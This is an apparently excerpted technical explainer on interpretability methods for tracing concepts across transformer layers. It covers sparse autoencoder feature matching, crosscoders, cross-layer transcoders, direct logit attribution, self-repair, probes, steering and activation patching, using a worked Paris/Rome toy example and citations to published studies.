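The Jacobian lens can't follow a concept that has no vocabulary token of its own, such as "this sentence is a question". Another approach extracts concepts from each layer's hidden states, whether or not they correspond to words, and matches them across layers one at a time. This is more flexible than fitting a single matrix to map one layer to another, because a layer seems to encode more concepts than it has dimensions, so the matrix can't map each of them independently. The difficulty is deciding whether a concept at layer 5 is the same as one at layer 25.

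### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for extracting the concepts is a sparse autoencoder, which McCann also used to compare separately trained models. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f contains the strength of every feature. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only those above a threshold. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the hidden state h while keeping few features active. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, has hidden states of 2,304 numbers, and one set of autoencoders for it in Google's Gemma Scope collection has about 16,000 features per layer. In layers 5 to 24, about 70 to 80 of these are active on an average token.

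Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each layer, and shuffling an autoencoder's features doesn't change its reconstruction. Feature 7 at layer 19 therefore has no particular relation to feature 7 at layer 20, even if both autoencoders have learned the same concepts.

### Pairing features by their weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for the reordering of one layer's features that best fits the next layer's. With decoder directions d_i at layer A and e_j at layer B, they pair every feature i with a different feature π(i) so that the total

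‖d_1 − e_π(1)‖² + ‖d_2 − e_π(2)‖² + …

is as small as possible. Their main experiments also compared the encoder weights, but using only the decoder worked about as well. The method doesn't need any text, because it only looks at the autoencoders' weights.

This method fails in the Paris example. In the intermediate layer, the Paris feature points along (0,1) and the Rome feature along (−1,0). In the last layer, the Paris feature points along (1,0) and the Rome feature along (0,1). Pairing the cities correctly gives a total squared distance of 2 + 2 = 4. Pairing early Paris with late Rome and early Rome with late Paris gives 0 + 4 = 4, so the two pairings tie. Matching by direction relies on concepts turning so little between layers that the right partner is still the closest one.

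Matching features by cosine similarity may be reasonable between neighbouring layers of a real model. If 16,000 features pointed in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08. If a concept's direction turned by 29° from one layer to the next, its old and new directions would have a cosine of 0.87, so the match should be easy to find.

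Balagansky and colleagues tested their matched feature pairs on Gemma 2 by asking a language model whether the written descriptions of the two features meant the same thing. Almost no pairs matched in meaning in the first layers, and the share that did began to rise after layer 10. When they matched features from layer 10, 12 or 20 to progressively later layers, the similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

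The poor result in early layers doesn't show that features vanish there, because paired features were still sometimes active together even where their descriptions never matched. The early autoencoders also used very different numbers of features, ranging from an average of 59 per token at layer 3 to 141 at layer 2. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar numbers, the pairs better predicted the next layer's hidden states. Some of the apparent change between early layers therefore comes from the autoencoders.

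They also used the pairs to skip a layer. They encoded a hidden state with one layer's autoencoder, moved each feature's strength to its partner, and decoded the result with the next layer's autoencoder. After layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions, but passing on the first autoencoder's reconstruction without matching worked at least as well. Matching should have helped if feature directions changed a lot at each layer and the pairs captured that change. Either the directions change little between neighbouring late layers of Gemma 2, or errors in the pairing cancel the benefit.

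Later work has revised some of these results. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, found that matching each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity explained more variance between layers 14 and 15 than the one-to-one pairing did. Their method also allows several features to share a partner, which matters when concepts merge or split. For example, if an early feature for European capitals became separate features for Paris and Rome, a one-to-one pairing would have to match one of the two with an unrelated feature.

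*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) tested a newer method on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, matching features between consecutive layers, between the middle and last layers, and between the first and last. A language model judged substantially more of the new method's pairs to be similar than of the earlier methods' pairs. But when the researchers replaced features with their partners, the new method was only competitive on prediction error and explained variance. The earlier methods must have missed many pairs with similar meanings, but finding those pairs helped less in reconstructing the model's states.

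### Tracing where a feature comes from

Laptev and colleagues also wanted to know whether a feature was already in the residual stream or whether the layer had created it. They compared each feature's direction at the end of a layer with the features of the previous hidden state and with those of the attention and feed-forward blocks' writes. The closest matches give four cases:

| Match in the previous hidden state | Match in a block's write | Label |
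|---|---|---|
| Close | Not close | Translated (carried over) |
| Close | Close | Processed |
| Not close | Close | Newborn |
| Not close | Not close | Unexplained |

To check these labels, they ran Gemma 2 2B on ordinary web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which of each active feature's matches were active on the same token. The three scores differed between features with different active matches, so the cosines contain information about where features come from.

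The largest group overall, however, was features with no active match, which were especially common in layers 0 to 5. From about layer 16, more features had a match only in the previous hidden state, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the feed-forward write. This suggests that later layers create fewer new features. The same feature could fall into different groups on different tokens, so it is hard to give a fixed share of features that persist or vanish.

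Laptev and colleagues suggest that many unmatched features are due to sporadic activity or matching errors. Turning is another possible cause. In the Paris example, early Paris is the closest earlier direction to late Rome, with a cosine of 1, but it is never active when the answer is Rome. If the feed-forward block made the later write, that write would be active, at 45° to late Rome. The method would then count Rome as newborn at the last layer, although the layer had only turned an existing answer.

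A trace through many layers combines several such matches. One of Laptev and colleagues' traces follows a feature about particle physics. At layer 7, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a feed-forward feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 with the closest feature in the previous hidden state, which is about dark matter. A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 73°. From the angle alone, we can't tell whether the direction for one concept has rotated or the trace has moved to a related concept.

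It is also uncertain whether chains of short matches work better than direct matches. Laptev and colleagues prefer chains because a concept can change too much between distant layers to be matched directly. Balagansky and colleagues found that chains worked for nearby layers but then diverged, while direct matches remained good in the later layers. In those later layers of Gemma 2, errors in the chain seem to accumulate faster than the feature directions change.

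### Similar directions with different effects

A feature's direction can have different effects at different layers, like the vector (0,2) in the Paris example. Laptev and colleagues address part of this problem by removing a feature's predecessor from the hidden state and checking whether the feature switches off by the end of the layer. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so ranking by cosine similarity helps find causes.

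In most cases, though, switching the feature off required removing all its active predecessors, and even then it often stayed on. The test excluded features with no active match, so the result doesn't apply to the largest group. Switching off a later feature this way shows that it depends on the earlier one, but not that the two have the same effect on the model's output. The residual stream carries a direction forward whether or not any block uses it, so removing the direction will often switch off a later feature that lies along it.

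Evidence from outside the matching procedure gives one trace some support. Earlier work had found that strongly amplifying a layer-12 feature for mentions of London made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. When Laptev and colleagues traced the feature back, they found fashion-related features in the first half of the model. The trace would be more convincing if they had used it to predict the effect beforehand, since a chain of loosely related features can explain a known result in many ways.

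### Features that depend on the training run

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports. So a feature may have no match at the next layer just because that layer's autoencoder divided the concepts differently.

One control is to train two autoencoders on the same layer and match their features. A 50% match rate between adjacent layers would indicate little change if the same-layer rate were 60%, but a large change if it were 95%. Without this baseline, we can't interpret the share of unmatched features as the share that the model has removed or rotated.

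### One autoencoder for all layers

Learning a single set of features for all layers removes the need to match separate sets. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the hidden states of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature then has the same number and direction at every layer. When they replaced a layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, prediction error (cross-entropy) rose by 0.40 to 0.57 in five Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B, so the features missed some of what the models use.

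They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones. To test this, they measured the variance of the layers at which each feature was active. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a single feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, so most features appeared at many depths. But on a single token, a feature's variance was about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. A typical feature was active at one or a few neighbouring layers on each token, and those layers differed between tokens.

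The quarter turn in the Paris example produces the same pattern. A shared autoencoder needs the three directions (0,1), (−1,0) and (1,0). The feature along (0,1) is active at the intermediate layer when the answer is Paris and at the last layer when it is Rome, so it appears at both layers across prompts but at only one for any given prompt. Lawson and colleagues' two ratios would be 33% and 0%. We would therefore expect their result if directions turn with depth and different concepts use the same direction at different layers. The result could also arise without turning if models compute the same concept earlier in some texts than in others and soon delete it. The autoencoder also keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature could drop out because others became stronger.

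To test the first explanation, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to bring every layer closer to the last layer's coordinates before encoding. On single tokens, features spread over more layers, as expected if the lens undoes some of the turning. But over all tokens, their spread fell to between 37% and 41%. This could happen if the lens separates different concepts that had been sharing a direction, but Lawson and colleagues found the result surprising and concluded that the lens hadn't changed their overall findings much. The tuned lens is an imperfect correction because many features may have little to do with the next-token predictions it learns from.

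### Crosscoders

Lawson and colleagues' method treats features as the same if they have the same direction. A crosscoder instead treats them as the same if they are active on the same inputs, and lets the direction change with depth. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic in a note that they call preliminary. The encoder reads all the layers at once and adds up what it finds:

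f = ReLU(W_enc¹ h_1 + W_enc² h_2 + … + W_encᴸ h_L + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder has a separate matrix for each layer, but the same list of strengths f goes into all of them:

ĥ_ℓ = W_decˡ f + b_decˡ, where l is the layer ℓ

If d_(i,ℓ) is feature i's decoder vector at layer ℓ, training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i · (‖d_(i,1)‖ + ‖d_(i,2)‖ + … + ‖d_(i,L)‖)

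The first term is the reconstruction error over all layers, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. A feature that matters at only a few layers can have decoder vectors close to zero at the other layers.

For the Paris example, two features are enough:

| Feature | Decoder at the intermediate layer | Decoder at the last layer | Strength when the answer is Paris | Strength when the answer is Rome |
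|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0,1) | (1,0) | 2 | 0 |
| Rome | (−1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | 2 |

The encoder can compute the strength of Paris by adding half the second number of the intermediate state to half the first number of the last state. This gives 1 + 1 = 2 when the answer is Paris and 0 + 0 = 0 when it is Rome. For Paris, multiplying the strength by the two decoder vectors returns (0,2) and (2,0), so the reconstruction is exact at both layers. The 90° angle between the decoder vectors recovers the turn without matching features afterwards.

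The sparsity penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 (times λ) on either prompt. Two separate autoencoders with two features each would have the same total penalty, 2 at each layer. The crosscoder needs half as many features, but merging them doesn't lower the penalty. If the penalty used the length of both decoder vectors joined into one, it would fall to 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8, and merging features would lower the total loss even where it made the reconstruction slightly worse.

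### How far crosscoder features turn

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a lot of linearly related content, which separate autoencoders represent repeatedly. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

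Most features were strongest at one layer and faded in both directions, some abruptly and many gradually. Many had substantial decoder vectors at most or even all layers. When Lindsey and colleagues limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed smoothly with window size, with no particular size beyond which wider windows stopped helping. Features therefore don't seem to span one typical number of layers.

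The features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features hardly rotated across the layers where they were active, while others rotated quickly but persisted through the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues show this in plots of individual features and don't give an average angle, so we can't use their results to decide between Henry's and Oskin's rates. The results are still useful because pairing features by cosine tends to miss the ones that have rotated most.

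A second experiment suggests how a feature's direction changes between layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before a feed-forward block and on what that block adds to the stream. The features fell into three clear groups, found only before the block, only in the block's output, or in both. For features found in both, the two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was weak and varied widely. The block seems to add many existing features again along a somewhat different direction. If a feature has length 2 in the stream and the block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the sum points 27° away from the original.

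In the same experiment, features merged into more abstract ones. One feature was active on words for uniqueness, and its main inputs were separate features for words such as "special" and "exceptional". Lindsey and colleagues say that this pattern is common but that their evidence for it is anecdotal.

Grouping by shared activity can merge distinct concepts. In the earlier question about the capital of the country that contains Lyon, (0,2) at the intermediate layer means France and (2,0) at the last layer means Paris. If France and Paris always occurred together, a crosscoder would represent them as one feature that rotates by 90°, even though the change came from retrieving a fact. Ordinary text often mentions France without Paris, which should separate these two. Concepts that nearly always occur together are harder to separate, so what looks like drift between them may be a step in the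 model's computation.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is trained to imitate a feed-forward block, predicting the block's output from its input using a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea to many layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

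ŷ_ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here a_k contains the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the feed-forward block at layer ℓ. A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. These vectors describe what the feature adds at each layer, so the angle between two of them doesn't measure how far the feature's direction in the residual stream has turned.

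Several layers may each compute part of the same feature, as if they were one wide layer. Separate transcoders for each layer would represent the feature several times, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. Lindsey and colleagues found features that grow over several layers. This fits the idea, but they note that one layer could instead create the feature and the next amplify it.

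Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. On prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, the replacement gave the same next token 50% of the time, more often than a replacement built from separate transcoders for each layer. To study a single prompt, they added the remaining error back in, which made the two models' outputs identical. Because identical outputs don't guarantee the same mechanism, they also changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those the replacement predicted. The effects generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

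The advantage of cross-layer transcoders over separate transcoders may not be general. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two in an image model and found very similar accuracy, with at most a slight advantage for the cross-layer version. Both came close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced all layers at all positions.

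### When a transcoder skips a step

A decoder that writes to many layers can also skip an intermediate step that the model actually performs. Suppose the model first maps Lyon to France and later maps France to Paris. A cross-layer transcoder could have a single early feature for questions about Lyon that writes France at layer 10 and Paris at layer 20. The predicted outputs would be right, but no feature would read France and produce Paris.

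The training objective can favour this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If one feature has two decoder vectors of length 1, the joined length is √2, about 1.4, whereas two separate features with one such vector each have a combined length of 2. Their penalty also levels off for large values, so the penalty for one feature can be as little as half the penalty for two. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder penalty adds up the lengths instead, so it is no lower for one feature than for two.

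*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean network with known internal steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. In real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggested very different explanations for the same behaviour. This evidence is preliminary because nobody knows the models' true intermediate steps.

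Per-layer transcoders can't settle the question because they have their own problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely transcoders match the original feed-forward blocks in their response to small input changes, using three sizes of Gemma 3. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine scores were 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the scores of the blocks' own neurons. Most of the transcoders' agreement with the blocks came from features that were close copies of neurons.

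Researchers can check this more directly by editing the suspected intermediate step in the original model. If replacing France with Italy at layer 15 changes the answer to Rome, the later layers must be using the country. A transcoder that maps Lyon directly to Paris would predict no change. This check only works when researchers already suspect which step is missing and know its direction at that layer, for example from a Jacobian lens.

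## Crediting layers for what the model does

Papers on language models often contain statements like "layer 12 decides the answer". Such a statement can mean that layer 12 writes the answer into the residual stream, that a lens or probe can first detect the answer there, or that changing layer 12 changes the output. Researchers test each meaning with a different method, and these methods can identify different layers in the same model. Drift causes part of the disagreement, because many of the methods use one layer's directions to interpret another layer.

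### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a token's final logit into the contributions of the separate writes. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens to single components. It decodes one write at a time instead of the whole hidden state. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token t is

logit_t = u_t · (g ⊙ h_L) / s

Here u_t is the token's read-out direction, g is the learned scale of the last normalisation (⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate), and s is the root mean square of the last hidden state h_L. Since h_L is the embedding plus all the writes, a write w contributes

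c_t(w) = u_t · (g ⊙ w) / s

Every write has to share the same s. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes s at its value from the model's actual run, so the contributions add up exactly to the logit. With plain RMSNorm, the last Paris state (2,0) has s = √2, so the logits are 1.41 for Paris and 0 for Rome. Normalising the writes (0,2) and (2,−2) separately and adding the results would instead give 1 and 0.41.

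Some papers, such as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), drop the normalisation from the formula. Leaving out s doesn't change which write contributes most within one prompt, but it makes the sizes of contributions hard to compare between prompts.

For the Paris example we can leave out s again, and assume that the early layer wrote the whole intermediate state:

| Answer | Write | Contribution to Paris | Contribution to Rome |
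|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Early layer: (0,2) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris | Late layer: (2,−2) | 2 | −2 |
| Rome | Early layer: (−2,0) | −2 | 0 |
| Rome | Late layer: (2,2) | 2 | 2 |

When the answer is Paris, the late layer gets all the credit although it only rotates the content, and the early layer seems to push the output towards Rome.

Many researchers instead attribute the difference between two logits to the layers, since only differences affect the probabilities. In the example, when the answer is Paris, the early layer contributes −2 and the late layer 4 to the difference in favour of Paris. When the answer is Rome, the early layer contributes 2 and the late layer 0 to the difference in favour of Rome. Credit shifts from the late layer to the early one, even though each layer has the same function in both cases.

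McGrath and colleagues distinguish a write's direct effect, which is its contribution to the logit, from its total effect, which is how much the logit changes when we replace the write and let the later layers respond. If we remove the early write in the Paris example, the late layer has nothing to turn and the Paris logit falls from 2 to 0. The early write therefore has a total effect of 2, although its direct effect is 0. Removing the late write also lowers the logit by 2, so the total effects add up to 4 for a logit of only 2 and can't be read as shares of the credit.

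The two measures often disagree in real models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) patched the 45 components with the highest direct effects in a Chinchilla model and found that the total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". But in Pythia-1B, *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that the attention head picked out by direct logit attribution also ranked first in head-by-head patching. That head is in layer 10 of 16, so its output passes through only a few more layers.

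Attribution assumes that a write reaches the unembedding in the direction it started with, so it should be less reliable for writes made further from the output. When Oskin tested this in his 12-layer model, a write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one made in the last third kept up to eight tenths.

He also tried to predict how strongly one component drives a later one. When he scored the earlier component's write through the unembedding and the later component's input in its own layer's frame, the predictions had a correlation of −0.02 with the real effects. Scoring both in the later layer's frame raised the correlation to a still modest 0.28. Someone who had used only the unembedding would have concluded that the components weren't connected. Attribution with cross-layer features avoids some of this problem because the features have separate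 directions for each layer.

### Erasure by later layers

A later layer can also delete a write after other components have used it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with 512 dimensions. They followed the output b of one attention head in the first layer by computing

(a · b) / ‖b‖²

for the residual stream a at each later point. The ratio is 1 while the output is fully present and 0 once it is gone. It stayed near 1 until the attention block of the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it.

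To check that the six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from what the six read. This raised the ratio after that block from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the deletion depended on the six heads reading the first head's output.

This makes direct logit attribution misleading. In one example, the model correctly predicted "bottom" after a prompt about something in a cupboard that was "either on the top or on the". Attribution gave the first-layer head substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". But that credit hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times. The head apparently pushes the output towards "bottom" whatever the text, so it can't explain why the model chose the word here. The same change of input made a large difference for four other heads with high credit on each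 prompt.

The evidence comes from one head in one small model. It also shows only that a direction disappeared, which can happen when the frame turns between layers. In the Paris example, the late layer only turns the content to a new direction, but by the ratio above it erases 100% of the early write. Distinguishing erasure from turning requires checking whether the content is still present along another direction, for example by training a new probe after the deletion.

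### Self-repair after an ablation

The obvious way to find a write's total effect is to ablate it by replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. Later components may compensate for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this self-repair as the gap between the change expected from the direct effect and the actual change. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3.

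McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time with its output on other prompts, then recomputed the direct effect of every later block. In one example, replacing the output of the attention block at layer 18 made the one at layer 20 contribute much more. Later feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the source of self-repair.

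Oskin got a similar result when he removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the most credit for a prediction. The logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the amount attribution predicted. He warns that removing writes also shortens the last hidden state, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and rescales every logit. With raw logits, the ratio of actual to predicted drop in GPT-2 was negative. He recommends measuring the token's lead over its strongest competitor, because a shift common to all logits cancels out.

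"Repair" may be a misleading name. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components already counteract the earlier one in the intact model, and that an ablation removes what they were counteracting rather than causing them to react to damage. To test this, the researchers had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to values between their activity on a true statement and on the matching false one.

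The later components' contributions mostly followed straight lines. If these components switched on only after damage, their contributions should have stayed flat at first and then risen. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two further settings with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

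This is good evidence for the directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, but they chose those directions because the unembedding maps them to words for truth or falsehood. They suggest that earlier studies found only late compensating components because direct logit attribution works poorly far from the output. Their own selection method has the same weakness, and the four examples they feature are all in the last third of the model.

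A turning frame can also produce apparent self-repair. The early Paris write contributes 2 to the Rome logit, so attribution predicts that removing it will lower that logit by 2. But the logit stays at 0, because the late layer's −2 disappears too. This is complete self-repair by the usual definition, even though the late layer has only applied the same linear rule to a different input.

### The layer at which content appears

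In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Their results let us compare several answers to the question of where a model works something out. In one experiment, they cut off the image's influence and skipped its processing in a window of five layers, to find the window where this hurt performance most. In another, they checked whether the hidden states closest to each other belonged to questions with the same correct answer, such as "dog". They also trained a linear classifier on each layer to pick the right option.

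| What they looked for | LLaVA-7B | InternVL2-8B | OneVision-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the image's processing hurts most | Around layer 8 | Around layer 12 | Around layer 16 |
| Nearest neighbours most often share an answer | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
| Trained classifier reaches its plateau | Around layer 14 | Around layer 16 | Around layer 20 |
| Accuracy of the logit lens rises | Later | Later | Later |

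The rows measure different things, and the first uses the image positions while the others use the last token of the prompt. The classifier and the logit lens can be compared more directly. At its plateau, the classifier was about as accurate as the full model, so the information needed to pick the right option was already linearly decodable at those layers. Palacios and colleagues conclude that the later layers align this information with the vocabulary.

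Some of the delay may reflect a change of content, though. The letters assigned to the options varied between questions, and in later layers a question's nearest neighbours shared its correct letter instead of its object. After recognising a dog, a model still has to match "dog" to option B. A classifier can do part of that step itself, as can a tuned lens.

The layer at which a computation first becomes readable also depends on the lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin gave a 12-layer model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completed with "worst". The writes that turn "best" into "worst" became readable at layer 9 with the logit lens and at layer 3 with the tuned lens, which also decoded a write at layer 5 to "opposite".

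The six layers are less certain than they look, because they come from one prompt in one training run of a model with unusual feed-forward units. Oskin also decoded with the logit lens at the final position, but with the tuned lens at whichever position best fitted the task for each write. This gave the tuned lens more chances to find a relevant word. In his list of the top five tokens per write, "worst" is fifth at layer 3 and doesn't appear again until layer 9.

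His averages are stronger evidence that the choice of lens matters. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was 5% to 8% with the logit lens and 30% to 36% with a fitted linear lens. A fitted lens may itself add some of the information it decodes, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the earlier onset is the true one. But reporting an onset without naming the lens is close to meaningless.

### Probes and steering directions at other layers

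In the Paris example, a probe that adds the two numbers in the hidden state separates the cities perfectly at the intermediate layer, with 2 for Paris and −2 for Rome. At the last layer the sum is 2 for both, so the same probe returns Paris every time. A new probe trained there would subtract the second number from the first and separate the cities perfectly again. The directions the two probes use, (1,1) and (1,−1), are at right angles.

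Applying a probe trained at one layer to another tests whether the two layers use the same direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe at each layer to predict a model's preferences and applied it at every other layer. Probes transferred well among layers from 26 on, but probes from early layers did poorly on late ones and vice versa. The early directions were close to orthogonal to the later ones, so the paper's description of a single axis that stays stable across most of the network fits the later layers but not the early ones.

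The same issue arises for steering vectors, which researchers add to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour. Suppose we add the difference between Rome and Paris at the last layer, (−2,2), to the early Paris state. This gives (−2,4), which the late layer turns into (4,2), and Paris still outscores Rome by the same margin. Adding the difference measured at the intermediate layer, (−2,−2), gives (−2,0) instead, and the answer becomes Rome.

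*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that steering vectors from different depths are comparable because the residual stream is additive. Additivity gives the vectors shared coordinates, but it doesn't guarantee that a direction means the same thing at every layer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the paper's vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, while a fourth, from layer 3, aligned with none of them. All of the paper's unaligned vectors come from very early layers. This could mean that the fourth vector changes the model's behaviour in another way, or only that layer 3 represents the same things in different directions. The paper also compares vectors reconstructed at one common layer, which removes the second explanation.

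Fine-tuning can also change the direction a probe finds while barely changing its accuracy. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B before and after reinforcement learning, always at the same layer. Probes ranked reasoning questions above factual ones almost perfectly in both versions, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only about 0.45. The task was easy, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96% accuracy. Many directions can work on an easy task, so the result is evidence that accuracy can hide a change of direction, but it is weak evidence about how reasoning is represented. Henry's measurements suggest that concept directions also turn a lot between layers.

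A linear probe can sometimes still work after the representation it was trained on has rotated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a model's probe unchanged to models derived from that model, and uses a probe trained on each new model as the ceiling for performance. Researchers could use the same control when they move a probe between layers. If the original probe does badly and one trained on the new layer does well, the information is there but its direction has changed. If both do badly, a linear probe can't recover the information at that layer.

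One way to compare layers is to measure them all against the same direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* does this in 18 models, using the read-out direction of the token that the model finally predicts. The paper keeps this direction fixed so that differences between layers reflect changes in the hidden states. If it used the direction of each layer's own top-ranked token instead, those differences would also reflect changes in the direction.

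That is a sound reason, but using a fixed direction makes the last layer's frame the standard for all the others. Like the logit lens, it can show when content reaches the read-out, but not when the model computed it. The paper's interventions support this caution, because disturbing the part of the stream that is only weakly aligned with the read-out still changed what the models wrote.

### Patching within a layer

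To apply activation patching to the Paris model, we run the model on the question about Italy, save its intermediate state (−2,0), and substitute it for (0,2) in the run about France. The late layer turns it into (0,2), and the model answers Rome. This works without knowing which direction represents Rome. Both states come from the same layer, so the copied state is already in the frame that the later weights use. Patching within a layer therefore avoids the main problem that drift causes for lenses.

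The patch shows that the copied state is enough to change the answer, but not what the state represents. It might represent Italy or Rome, and the patch would work either way. To distinguish them, we could copy the state into a question about the country's main language. If the model answers "Italian", the state probably represents Italy, although the model could also infer Italy from Rome.

Patching a hidden state also doesn't identify the layer that computed it. The residual stream accumulates each layer's output, so a patch at layer 12 copies everything that layers 1 to 12 have added. Testing layer 12 itself requires patching only what that layer adds. Even then, the percentages restored by different layers needn't sum to 100%. *In-Context Fixation* reports that patching the attention blocks of three layers, one at a time, restored 47.8%, 42.4% and 25.9% of the effect, which adds up to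 116%.

Failed patches are harder to interpret. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) studied three vision-language models that sometimes gave a wrong answer although the right one was readable at a middle layer. Copying in that layer's state from an example with a different answer almost never changed the prediction. The paper concludes that the readable information isn't causally active there. But it patched only some positions, and attention can bring the original answer back from the others. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) notes that a single patch may also underestimate an effect because neighbouring layers can share a representation, so it patches two or four layers together as a check.

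A layer can also affect the output when the relevant information can't be decoded accurately from it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching object positions in middle layers could change the predicted count, although a probe couldn't read the count accurately from those positions. Each position may hold something that later layers need for counting without holding the total. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found a similar pattern with function vectors, which make a model perform a task. Patching worked best at roughly the same layers as adding these vectors, even where the logit lens couldn't decode them.

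Patching can also create states that neither run would produce on its own. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped hidden states between a base model and its fine-tuned version. At layer 12, states from the fine-tuned model moved the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. The paper takes this as a sign that combining the two models has effects of its own. It also found that patching only two layers could miss a contribution confined to other layers, so it repeated the test at 12 layers.

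### Patching across layers and Patchscopes

Copying a state from one layer into another raises the problem of frames again. If we put the last layer's Rome state, (0,2), into the intermediate layer, the late layer turns it into (2,0) and the model outputs Paris.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied states from layers 2–4 of Qwen2-VL-2B into layers 25–27. Doing this for text tokens made the model's output collapse, with an average KL divergence of 11.36 from its normal output. For image tokens, the divergence was only 0.01. The paper concludes that image tokens are already fully processed when they enter the language model.

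However, late layers may ignore the image tokens. Palacios and colleagues found that removing the image from the last layers of other models didn't affect performance. If the same is true of Qwen2-VL-2B, almost any vector would pass this test. Copying in random vectors would check this. The collapse with text is also ambiguous, because early text states have a different frame from later ones and also lack much of their content.

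Patchscopes uses patching to have the model describe a hidden state in words. The researcher copies a state from one prompt into a second prompt designed to bring out its content. The second prompt might pair words with themselves ("cat → cat, hello → hello") and end with a placeholder, whose state the researcher replaces with the copied one. If the copied state represents Paris, the model should continue the prompt with "Paris".

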